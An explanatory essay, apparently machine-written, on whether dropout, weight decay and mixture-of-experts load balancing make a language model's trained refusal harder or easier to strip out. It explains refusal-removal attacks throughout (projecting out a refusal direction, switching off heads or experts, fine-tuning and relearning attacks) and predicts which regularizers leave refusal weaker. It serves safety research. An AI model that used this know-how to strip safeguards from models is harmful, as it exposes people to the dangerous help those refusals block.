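# Do dropout, weight decay and load balancing make refusal harder or easier to remove?

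## Refusal, the ways it is removed, and the regularizers in question

Refusal is a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers instil it late in training, and people who have a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can try to remove it. Their success may depend partly on the regularizers that developers chose for unrelated reasons. A regularizer is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Some regularizers push a network to spread a computation over many of its parts, while others leave it concentrated or compress it. Intuitively, a refusal mechanism with many working copies should be harder to disable than one with a single copy.

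Regularizers could also make it harder to remove abilities that language models acquire but developers would rather delete, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Regularizers act on weights and activations regardless of what a behaviour is for, so if spreading protects refusal, it may protect these abilities as well.

The regularizers in question are dropout, weight decay and load balancing. Developers' technical reports are direct evidence of which ones current models use. Any claim about how those settings affect the durability of refusal is an inference, because a developer that trains one large model with one setting has nothing to compare it with.

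### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages. The attention stage consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second stage, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, processes each token separately. Both stages add their output to a running vector called the residual stream:

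$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

Here x is the stream for one token as it enters the layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so later layers receive only the sum. Ten heads can write the same signal into the stream, so a behaviour with many sources can still be carried by a single direction.

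In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers replace the single MLP with many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Reflection's Beam, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is a typical modern example. Of its 52 layers, 49 contain 256 experts each, and each of those layers sends a token to 8 of its experts. Beam therefore uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters on each token.

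### How developers train refusal in

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Refusal comes mostly from the shorter post-training that follows. Reflection trained a separate copy of Beam for safety, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Reflection gave one model its safety policy and a request, and the model generated several chains of reasoning, each with an answer. A second model filtered out those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection wanted Beam to reason about safety without being given the policy, so it had another model rewrite the remaining reasoning to avoid reciting the policy, and it left the policy text out of the training examples.

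Next came reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded Beam for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. Training used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection then merged this safety model with a second one, trained for coding and other skills, by having a single model learn from both. In relative terms, reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger then lowered that refusal rate by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. In Reflection's own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

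Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety model's fine-tuning data, and safety tasks made up 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture. Refusal is thus a small, late addition to a network that pretraining has already shaped. A regularizer could affect refusal during pretraining, by changing the network it builds on, or during post-training, while the model is learning to refuse. Technical reports usually describe the pretraining settings in far more detail than the post-training settings, which makes the question harder to answer.

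### The refusal direction and the tests of durability

Researchers look for refusal inside a model by comparing its activations, the values that flow through the network as it reads a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

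$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Both averages come from the same layer and token position, and r has the same dimension as the residual stream. Any two sets of prompts will produce some difference of means, so finding one is weak evidence that refusal depends on it. The vector might instead track the topic or tone of a request. To learn whether refusal depends on r, one has to intervene on it and see what changes.

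Directional ablation deletes only the component along the refusal direction r from the model's activations. Researchers then count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to disable most refusal in the open chat models they tested.

In component ablation, researchers switch off chosen heads, neurons or experts, for example by setting their output to zero, and see what the model loses. If the model stops refusing when a few heads are switched off, the rest of the model could not replace them. If it still refuses, either other parts could produce refusal or the researchers chose the wrong heads.

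The remaining test, the fine-tuning attack, is further training that weakens or removes refusal. Unlike the ablations, it does not require locating refusal first, because training determines which weights to change, and it can change many at once. A model could resist component ablation well but fine-tuning poorly, so a claim that a regularizer makes refusal "robust" is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

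The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. The result depends on who or what judges the answers. Arditi and colleagues used two scores. One searched each answer for stock phrases of apology, which catches memorised refusals but does not distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish. The other used a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. They also ran standard tests of knowledge and mathematics before and after the intervention. This check matters as much as the score, because a model too damaged to write a sentence also stops refusing.

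### Unlearning and relearning

Refusal blocks access to a model's underlying knowledge without removing it. Data filtering can keep some knowledge out from the start, though filters are often coarse. Reflection removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual content from Beam's pretraining text, and it lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work. Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or capability from a trained model, ideally leaving everything else intact.

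A model that fails questions about the deleted subject may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to retrieve it. To tell which, researchers use a relearning attack: they train the unlearned model briefly, often on a small amount of related material, and measure how fast the capability returns. If it returns much faster than a model without the knowledge could learn it, the unlearning left a good deal of the knowledge in the model.

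Unlearning reverses the roles in refusal removal, since the developer removes a capability and the attacker tries to relearn it, hoping that some of it survived. The two cases also differ in how the model acquires the behavior. An unwanted capability usually develops during pretraining, which took 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's case, whereas refusal comes from a small set of examples at the end. The same regularizer might therefore spread a capability widely and hardly affect refusal.

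### What each regularizer does in a training step

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. A loss function measures the errors, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to reduce it. An optimizer then updates the weights. Dropout acts while the model processes the text, weight decay acts during the weight update, and load balancing either changes the loss or adjusts the router after the update.

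Dropout switches off a new random set of the network's parts at each training step. At a rate of 0.1, each feature has a one in ten chance of being set to zero, and the usual implementation scales up the remaining features to keep the average the same. A feature that works only alongside a particular other feature will sometimes fail, so the network does better if it has more than one way to reach the right answer. Head dropout does the same to whole attention heads. After training, dropout is turned off and all parts of the network are active.

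Weight decay is a steady pull of all weights towards zero. In its common form the update for a weight w is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,u - \eta\,\lambda\,w$$

where u is the nudge that the optimizer derives from the gradient, η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the weight decay setting. The pull looks tiny. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, used λ = 0.1 with a peak learning rate of 0.00026 for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), so each step at that rate shrank a weight by about 0.0026%. But the run spent some 280,000 steps at the peak or warming up to it. A weight that the gradient never supported would have halved about ten times over. Weights survive only if the data keep paying for them, and a spare copy of a mechanism that other parts already provide may not qualify.

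Load balancing exists because routers have a tendency to play favourites. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on learns more and scores higher, and so gets more tokens still; the neglected experts learn little. Uneven loads also waste hardware, since the busiest chip holds up the others. To counter this, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, added a balancing loss to the ordinary one:

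$$\text{loss}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \cdot N \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot P_i$$

N is the number of experts in the layer, f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigned to expert i across all the batch's tokens. The coefficient α sets the strength; Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

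With four experts and perfectly even routing, every f_i and P_i is 1/4, and N·Σ f_i·P_i is 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and of the probability and the others get 10% each, the sum rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If one expert gets everything, it reaches 4. The token fractions f_i jump whenever a token switches expert, so they have no usable gradient. The probabilities P_i are differentiable, and the gradient of the loss with respect to P_i is α·N·f_i, so the loss pushes P_i down harder for busier experts.

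Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the balancing loss as an extra regularization term whose gradients interfere with learning language. In their trials, routing collapsed when the loss was weak, and the model performed worse when it was strong. Their alternative gives each expert a bias b_i, which starts at zero and has no gradient passing through it. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the experts for a token, but weights the chosen experts' outputs by their original scores. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens each expert received. It raises b_i by a small fixed step (0.001 worked best) for experts with less than the average load and lowers it by the same step for those with more.

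Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the bias method gave lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and more even expert loads. For the larger model, perplexity was 7.92 with the bias method and 7.97 with the balancing loss. The busiest expert's load was 4% above an even share with the bias method, compared with 52% with the balancing loss.

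Both methods count as regularizers in the sense used here, because both steer the model away from lopsided solutions that might fit the text just as well. But they don't necessarily spread a particular behaviour across experts. A batch contains text of every kind, so the load can be even across the batch while a few experts handle nearly all the chemistry. Some developers therefore also apply a balancing loss within each sequence (a single stretch of training text), which discourages this specialisation.

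### Which of them current models use

Load balancing is standard in mixture-of-experts models, and since 2025 the usual recipe has combined a bias with a balancing loss. DeepSeek-V3, the model best known for the bias method, also kept a weak balancing loss within sequences (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). *Nemotron 3 Super* (Nvidia, 2026) pairs the bias with a standard balancing loss. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Arcee, 2026) keeps the loss within sequences but replaces the bias's fixed step with one that shrinks as the imbalance shrinks, because a bias that always moves by the same amount can never settle.

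| Model report | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Weight decay λ | Step of the bias | Coefficient of the balancing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 256 | 8 | about 0.24 at peak | 0.001, falling to 0 | 0.0005, within sequences |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 384 | 6, plus 1 shared by all tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001, within sequences |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 512 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001, standard form |

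Balancing on this scale works. At the end of Beam's pretraining the busiest expert carried 1.04 times an even share, averaged over layers.

Weight decay is routine too. Reflection reports Beam's weight decay as a shrinkage per step, which peaks at 0.00018. Dividing that by the peak learning rate gives the 0.24 in the table. The default elsewhere is 0.1, seemingly partly out of habit. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best value for pretraining loss was above 0.1 when models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that it fell with longer training. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), next-token models gained nothing from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, but leaving it out did severe damage when the same kind of model made 96 passes over 1 billion tokens.

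The use of dropout, by contrast, has declined. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the rate from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, and then to no reported use in large models. Dropout was mainly used to prevent memorisation, and a model trained for a single epoch, or one full pass through the training data, has little chance to memorise it. Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of another model, Pythia, with and without dropout. The versions without it did better at predicting text and in tests of grammar and question answering.

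Few developers state outright that their models use no dropout, but Nvidia does in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Reflection's tables of Beam's architecture and optimizer settings list no dropout rate, which is weaker evidence that Beam also uses none.

Dropout is still relevant for two reasons. First, pretraining is no longer strictly single-epoch. Beam, for example, was trained on its data 1.73 times on average, and on its code 2.32 times. Regularization is getting more attention as fresh text runs short. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports substantial gains from large weight decay when a small corpus is repeated, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies. Second, fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they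 fine-tuned their BERT models, including those pretrained without it. Models learn refusal during fine-tuning, so a developer could apply dropout then even if pretraining never used any.

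## What theory predicts for each regularizer

Suppose a network could produce its refusal signal with one attention head or with ten, and both would fit the training data equally well. A regularizer matters here only if it penalizes one arrangement more than the other. For dropout and weight decay, a few lines of algebra give the difference in penalty. Researchers derived these results for small or idealised networks, and none of them tried to remove refusal, so applying them to refusal is an inference.

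### Dropout

Let the refusal signal be a sum of contributions, S = Σ w_i·x_i, where x_i is the activation of component i and w_i is the weight on it. At rate p, dropout sets each contribution to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1−p. If m_i is 1 when component i survives and 0 when it doesn't, the noisy signal is

$$\tilde{S} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\, w_i x_i$$

Since m_i averages 1−p, the noisy signal still averages S. The variance of m_i is p(1−p), and dividing by (1−p)² turns that into p/(1−p). The components drop out independently, so their variances add:

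$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{S}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

With a squared-error loss, dropout raises the expected loss by exactly this amount. Refusal requires the total S, but the network can reduce the variance by changing how its components share that total. Moving a little from a larger contribution to a smaller one always lowers the sum of squares, so it is smallest when all n components contribute equally, which gives S²/n.

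At p = 0.5, the factor p/(1−p) is 1. A single head supplying a signal of size 1 gives a variance of 1, while ten heads supplying 0.1 each give 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. At p = 0.1, the usual rate in older language models, the variances are 0.11 and 0.011. Using ten heads still cuts the variance to a tenth, but the pressure to spread the signal across heads is only a ninth as strong as at p = 0.5.

Dropout should spread refusal over whichever kind of unit it switches off. Head dropout should spread it over attention heads. Dropout on single features should spread it over features, but those could all come from one head.

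Language models are trained on probabilities, not squared errors, and this changes the size of the effect. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives the penalty for a family of models that includes logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of a yes-or-no outcome. To a good approximation, the penalty on each example is the variance above multiplied by ½·q(1−q). The factor q(1−q) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Spreading the signal further therefore reduces the penalty only slightly when the model is already nearly certain to refuse. The approximation tends to be too low for very confident predictions, so the true penalty probably shrinks less than 25-fold between these two cases.

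Wager and colleagues also found that dropout penalizes rare but informative features only lightly, because a weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its feature is zero. They simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least one active informative feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Refusal is probably rare in the same way, since safety examples were only 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for Beam's safety model. Weight decay shrinks a refusal weight at every step, including the many steps that contain no harmful request, while dropout affects the weight only when the model uses it.

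The equal split also holds with a hidden layer in between, at least in a linear network. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, showed that training such a network with dropout amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lVert u_i\rVert^2\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

where v_i holds the incoming weights of hidden unit i, u_i holds its outgoing weights, and r is the number of hidden units. They proved that at every global minimum the product ‖u_i‖·‖v_i‖ is the same for all hidden units. In a special case where the incoming and outgoing weights are tied together, this is true of every local minimum too, however low the dropout rate. When they trained linear networks with 20 and 80 hidden units, the differences between units shrank steadily towards zero, and faster at higher dropout rates.

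In deep nonlinear networks, the dropout penalty can be negative and often doesn't rise steadily with the dropout rate, according to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016). Dropout can also produce negative weights when the right output is a positive multiple of the inputs, so some units offset others. The equal split is therefore a firm prediction only for contributions that simply add up. Attention heads add their outputs in the residual stream, so the argument applies at that point, but it doesn't cover what later layers do with the sum.

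### Weight decay

If doubling the weights of any one layer in a circuit of L layers doubles the output, as in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) without bias terms, then multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by $c^L$. Classical weight decay penalises the circuit's squared norm N, the sum of its squared weights.

Now replace the circuit with k parallel copies, each supplying 1/k of the output. Each copy needs $c^L = 1/k$, so $c = k^{-1/L}$, and its squared norm is $c^2 N = k^{-2/L} N$. Together the copies cost

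$$N_k = k \cdot k^{-2/L}\, N = k^{\,1-2/L}\, N$$

| Layers L | Exponent 1 − 2/L | Squared norm of ten copies, relative to one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 3/4 | 5.62 |

Weight decay thus favours copies with one layer, neither favours nor penalises copies with two, and penalises copies with three or more. With one layer, each copy's weights are a tenth of the original size and their squares a hundredth, so ten copies together have a tenth of the original squared norm. With three layers, scaling every weight to 46% of its size cuts the output to a tenth. Each copy then keeps about a fifth of the original squared norm, so ten copies together have about twice the original.

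The same exponent appears in published results. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, studied networks made of parallel L-layer subnetworks and proved that weight decay is equivalent to a limit on $\sum_j |a_j|^{2/L}$, where a_j is the strength of subnetwork j. With k strengths of 1/k each, that sum is $k^{1-2/L}$. They describe the effect as sparsity, meaning that the network keeps a few subnetworks and drops the rest. For two layers, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) reduces weight decay to the sum of each neuron's input norm times its output norm. Splitting a neuron into identical copies doesn't change this sum. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) extends the 2/L scaling to deep ReLU networks in general.

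It isn't obvious which L applies to refusal, but it should count only the weights that each copy has to itself, because shared weights don't change the comparison. Ten heads, for example, can read the same features from the residual stream and write to the same place, sharing everything before and after them. An ordinary MLP neuron has one set of input weights and one set of output weights, so L = 2. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two input signals together before the output weights, so L is closer to 3. In an attention head, two matrices carry the content (L = 2), but the head also has weights that determine which tokens it reads from. Those don't shrink when the head's share of the output shrinks, so each extra head adds to the weight decay penalty. On this rough count, weight decay in a transformer should discourage spare copies of refusal, though less strongly than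 the model's total depth would suggest.

Weight decay also influences which of several circuits survives. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to answer unseen examples correctly. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. In their model, a circuit of strength w has a squared norm of $(w^{1/\kappa}P)^2$, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ corresponds to L above. They proved that when several circuits give the same answers on the training data and κ is 2 or more, the best solution under weight decay gives no strength to any circuit less efficient than the best one. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

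In one of their simulations, κ was 1.2 and the two circuits had norms of 1 and 2. By the formula, the more efficient circuit should end up eight times as strong as the other. A less efficient backup circuit for refusal would therefore shrink to about 11% of the signal, or vanish if κ were higher.

Varma and colleagues tested their theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. As they had predicted, memorising required larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general method did not. They also trained networks on dataset sizes where the two circuits were nearly matched, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of both. In further runs the balance shifted smoothly with dataset size, which is consistent with κ being below 2. The signal in a one-layer transformer passes through more than two weight matrices, so we would have expected only one circuit to remain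 if we had counted layers. Real networks may keep spare circuits more readily than the exponent implies.

### What the weight decay argument leaves out

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. Where normalisation cancels any change in the scale of a set of weights, training can shrink those weights, and so reduce the weight-decay penalty, without altering the output. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), weight decay and the learning rate then together determine how far the weights turn at each step, and so how fast they learn. The layer normalisation common in transformers cancels scale only for whole layers, so the relative strength of two mechanisms within a layer still matters. Residual connections let a signal skip layers, so a refusal mechanism may combine paths of several lengths, in which case no single value of L describes it.

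The formula assumes a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if every step uses the full dataset and training converges, then under mild conditions on its settings AdamW ends at a candidate optimum of a different problem, which is to minimise the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

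Such a cap reverses the prediction for deep circuits, because splitting a circuit into k copies shrinks each weight to $k^{-1/L}$ of its original size, which helps satisfy the cap at any depth. But at the default λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, far larger than typical weights in a language model, so it would rarely bind. Real training also uses small batches and stops before it converges. Varma and colleagues used AdamW too, and their networks behaved much as the squared-norm account predicts, which is some reason to keep using that account.

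With weight decay, the newer optimizer Muon instead keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix (the most the matrix can stretch a vector) below 1/λ, according to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025). Splitting a neuron into identical copies within its layer doesn't change that maximum stretch, so this limit gives no reason to expect more or fewer copies.

Researchers disagree about how much the weight norm explains grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, while their weight norms rose. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged grokking without weight decay as the main limitation of their account, and suspected that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. More recent evidence suggests that the norm determines when networks grok if weight decay is present. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking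 Timescale* (2026), networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decay settings of 3, 1 and 0.3 respectively, with little variation between runs at the same setting. These results from small networks doing arithmetic support the idea that weight decay removes wasteful circuits, but they are weak evidence of how thoroughly it does so for a rarely used behaviour in a model with billions of weights.

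### Load balancing

Load balancing constrains how often a router uses each expert. It places no constraint on what the experts compute, as a small example shows.

Suppose a router sends each of the 1,000 tokens in a batch to one of a layer's four experts. The model has to recognise a harmful request at 40 of those tokens. In one layout, expert 1 receives all 40 plus 210 ordinary tokens, and the other experts receive 250 ordinary tokens each. In another, every expert receives 10 of the 40 and 240 ordinary tokens. Either way, each expert handles 250 tokens, so every f_i is 1/4. If the router assigns nearly all of the probability for each token to the expert it selects, every P_i is also about 1/4.

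Both layouts therefore have the same balancing loss, but one is more fragile because switching off expert 1 takes away the expert for all 40 critical tokens, compared with only 10 in the other.

The bias method has the same limitation because it responds only to token counts, according to the formulas in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). A balancing loss within each sequence prevents one expert from processing a whole harmful conversation, but one expert can still process the decisive token of every such conversation, along with its fair share of the other tokens.

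Load balancing forces a behaviour onto several experts once the behaviour is common enough. In Beam, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an expert's even share is 3.1% of tokens. An expert that alone handled a function used on more than 3.1% of tokens would exceed that share. Recognising harmful requests is probably rarer than that in pretraining text.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, point out that load balancing doesn't prevent experts from duplicating one another either. They added a separate loss that penalises experts for responding alike to the same token. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, adding this loss to the balancing loss lowered perplexity. In their theoretical analysis, they also found that pushing experts to specialise is compatible with balancing.

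Balancing may still produce copies as a side effect. When a router spreads similar tokens over many experts, those experts learn from similar examples and may come to do similar things. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) measured redundancy between experts during training and concluded that the standard balancing loss increases it. Most of the redundancy appeared early, when the model's representations were changing quickly and routing was unstable. With the standard loss, the change in redundancy stayed above zero for most of training. With an alternative loss that encourages the router to treat similar tokens alike, it stayed close to zero.

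Refusal might not be affected by this overlap, since a model learns it late, after routing has settled. But if the experts it builds on are already near-duplicates, refusal might overlap across them too. Theory doesn't predict which will happen, and the only way to find out is to switch off experts in trained models.

### Component redundancy and directional redundancy

So far, redundancy has meant component redundancy, where several parts can each produce the same behaviour. How well it protects against component ablation depends on how much of the signal the model needs. If ten heads each supply a tenth of the refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever at least half the signal is present, an attacker has to find and switch off six heads to stop it refusing.

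Directional ablation is another matter. Let r̂ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and let each of the ten heads write 0.1·r̂ into the residual stream. Directional ablation replaces the stream x with

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

The ten heads all write along the same line, and their contributions add up to r̂. Projecting out r̂ therefore removes every contribution, however many heads there are. An attacker does not need to know which heads were responsible.

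To resist this attack, a model needs directional redundancy, where several independent directions carry the behaviour and removing one leaves the others. A single head can write to several directions, so a model might have either kind of redundancy without the other.

Refusal resists removal of a single direction only to the extent that its directions vary separately from one prompt to the next, and perpendicular directions don't always do so. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 that both signal harm. If every harmful prompt activates both equally, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts points along a + b, and projecting out that direction removes both signals. If half of the harmful prompts instead activate only a and the other half only b, the difference is (a + b)/2. Removing that direction from the activations of a prompt that activated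 only a leaves (a − b)/2, so half the signal along a survives.

Dropout doesn't encourage heads to write in different directions. Suppose ten heads write vectors c_i that must add up to v. Dropout then adds noise of p/(1−p)·Σ‖c_i‖². Any part of c_i perpendicular to v must be canceled by the other heads, but it still adds to the sum of squares. The noise is therefore lowest when every head writes v/10.

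The analysis by Mianjy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their linear network, the lowest dropout penalty for a given input-output map is proportional to the square of the map's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its strengths along its separate directions. Minimising this penalty reduces the map's strength along every direction and eliminates the weakest directions. Dropout therefore produces many equally important hidden units that together implement a map with few directions.

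Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, observed a similar effect in nonlinear networks and called it condensation. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to fit a curve, using initial settings that normally keep each neuron's input weights close to their random starting values. With dropout, the neurons clustered into a few orientations, so many neurons responded to the same feature. Random noise from training on batches of two examples did not have this effect. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct orientations in an image classifier. Zhang and Xu note that condensation is not universal and doesn't occur when the training set is a single example.

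Weight decay also makes extra directions expensive. For a linear network of depth L that implements a matrix A, *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_{2}$-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) gives the smallest possible squared norm as

$$R(A;L) = L\sum_i s_i(A)^{2/L}$$

where the singular values s_i are the strengths of A along its separate directions. Ten directions of strength 0.1 cost as much as one of strength 1 when L = 2, and 2.15 times as much when L = 3. Ten directions at full strength, any of which could trigger refusal alone, cost ten times as much at every depth. Training doesn't always find the cheapest solution, however. With more than two layers, the penalised problem can have local minima that keep more directions than the task requires.

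Language models may show the same tendency. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that larger weight decay in pretraining makes representations more linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum of activations distinguishes one category of text from another more accurately. The study did not test whether this holds for harmful and harmless requests, but if it does, one direction might capture more of the difference between them.

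There is no obvious reason for load balancing to affect directions in the residual stream, because all the experts in a layer write to the same stream and the balancing formulas contain only token counts and routing probabilities.

### Fine-tuning attacks

Further training changes all the copies of a mechanism at once, so ten copies needn't take an attacker ten times as long to remove. The circuit model from the weight decay argument gives a rough estimate. Let each of k copies be a chain of L weights, all equal to $k^{-1/L}$, so that each copy supplies 1/k of the refusal signal. The signal changes by $k^{-(L-1)/L}$ per unit change in any one weight, and there are kL weights.

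Under plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the signal, so the signal initially falls at a rate proportional to $k^{2/L-1}$. Compared with a single copy, ten copies make it fall ten times as fast when L = 1, equally fast when L = 2, and 0.46 times as fast when L = 3. Adam and similar optimizers move every weight by roughly the same amount regardless of its gradient, so the rate is proportional to $k^{1/L}$. With these optimizers, ten copies speed up the loss of refusal at every depth, by a factor of 2.15 when L = 3.

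This crude calculation ignores interactions between refusal and everything else the model does. But it shows that copies don't reliably protect against further training, because the gradient pushes them all in the same direction.

For weight decay, the closest experiment by Varma and colleagues is on what they call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and kept training them on only part of the data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on unseen examples fell almost to zero, and the result was practically the same at every weight decay strength they tried. If refusal behaves like modular addition, an attacker's choice of weight decay should matter less than the data.

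The developer's choice of weight decay could matter more. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, models of up to 4 billion parameters learned better from fine-tuning across 12 tasks if they were pretrained with weight decay above the default of 0.1. One of the tasks was safety training, scored by the harmfulness of the models' answers. The best pretraining value for later reasoning performance was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. A model that adapts more readily should be easier to teach to refuse, but it may also be easier to train out of refusing, which the study did not test.

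### The predictions

The table shows how using more of each regularizer is expected to change how hard refusal is to remove. The entries for dropout under the two kinds of ablation are the best supported. The fine-tuning column is the most speculative.

| Regularizer | Component ablation | Directional ablation | Fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Harder, if dropout acted on the same kind of component that the attacker switches off | No harder, and possibly easier, because the copies share a direction | No dependable change; the effect of copies varies with depth and optimizer |
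| Weight decay | Easier if each copy has three or more layers of its own, unchanged at two, harder at one; uncertain under AdamW | Easier, because extra directions raise the weight norm | Possibly easier after strong weight decay in pretraining |
| Load balancing | No firm prediction; harder only if balancing leaves experts with overlapping functions | No change | No prediction |

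## Experiments that vary the regularizer and measure redundancy

Several research groups have trained networks with different regularizers and measured how well each network withstands damage or editing. These experiments are direct evidence on whether a regularizer creates redundancy. None of the experiments involved refusal, so applying the results to refusal is an inference.

### Dropout and the editing of facts

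Liu and colleagues, who found that dropout made their pretrained models worse, also tested whether it made them harder to edit. They pretrained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters at dropout rates of 0 and 0.3, and the larger one at 0.15 as well. They pretrained BERT, which fills in masked words, at 0 and 0.1. Only the BERT models went through the editing tests, so the comparison is between no dropout and a rate of 0.1. (Liu and colleagues describe this model as BERT-base in the main text and BERT-Large in an appendix.)

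Each edit replaced a true fact with a false one. The facts came from a dataset with many phrasings of each relation, such as "the capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital city is Paris". Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers within each relation, so the model might have to learn that the capital of France is Rome. They then tested the edits on held-out phrasings.

They used two editing methods. MEND changes the model's weights. It starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use, and a small helper network converts that gradient into a change to the MLP weights. The helper network learns by minimising

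$$L = c\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{loc}}$$

where L_edit is low when the model gives the new answer, L_loc is low when its predictions on unrelated facts stay the same, and c sets the balance.

ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. It replaces an activation vector h with

$$E(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1 (four in this experiment). Rh gives the components of h along these directions, and ReFT replaces them with learned values, Wh + b. Everything perpendicular to those directions stays the same. If R has a single row r̂ and W and b are zero, the formula becomes h − (h·r̂)r̂, which is directional ablation. ReFT therefore generalizes the attack that removes refusal.

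After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the models without dropout. The difference was statistically significant across five random seeds (p < 0.0001), but Liu and colleagues call these models "slightly more editable" and show the size of the gap only in a chart. There was no significant difference with ReFT.

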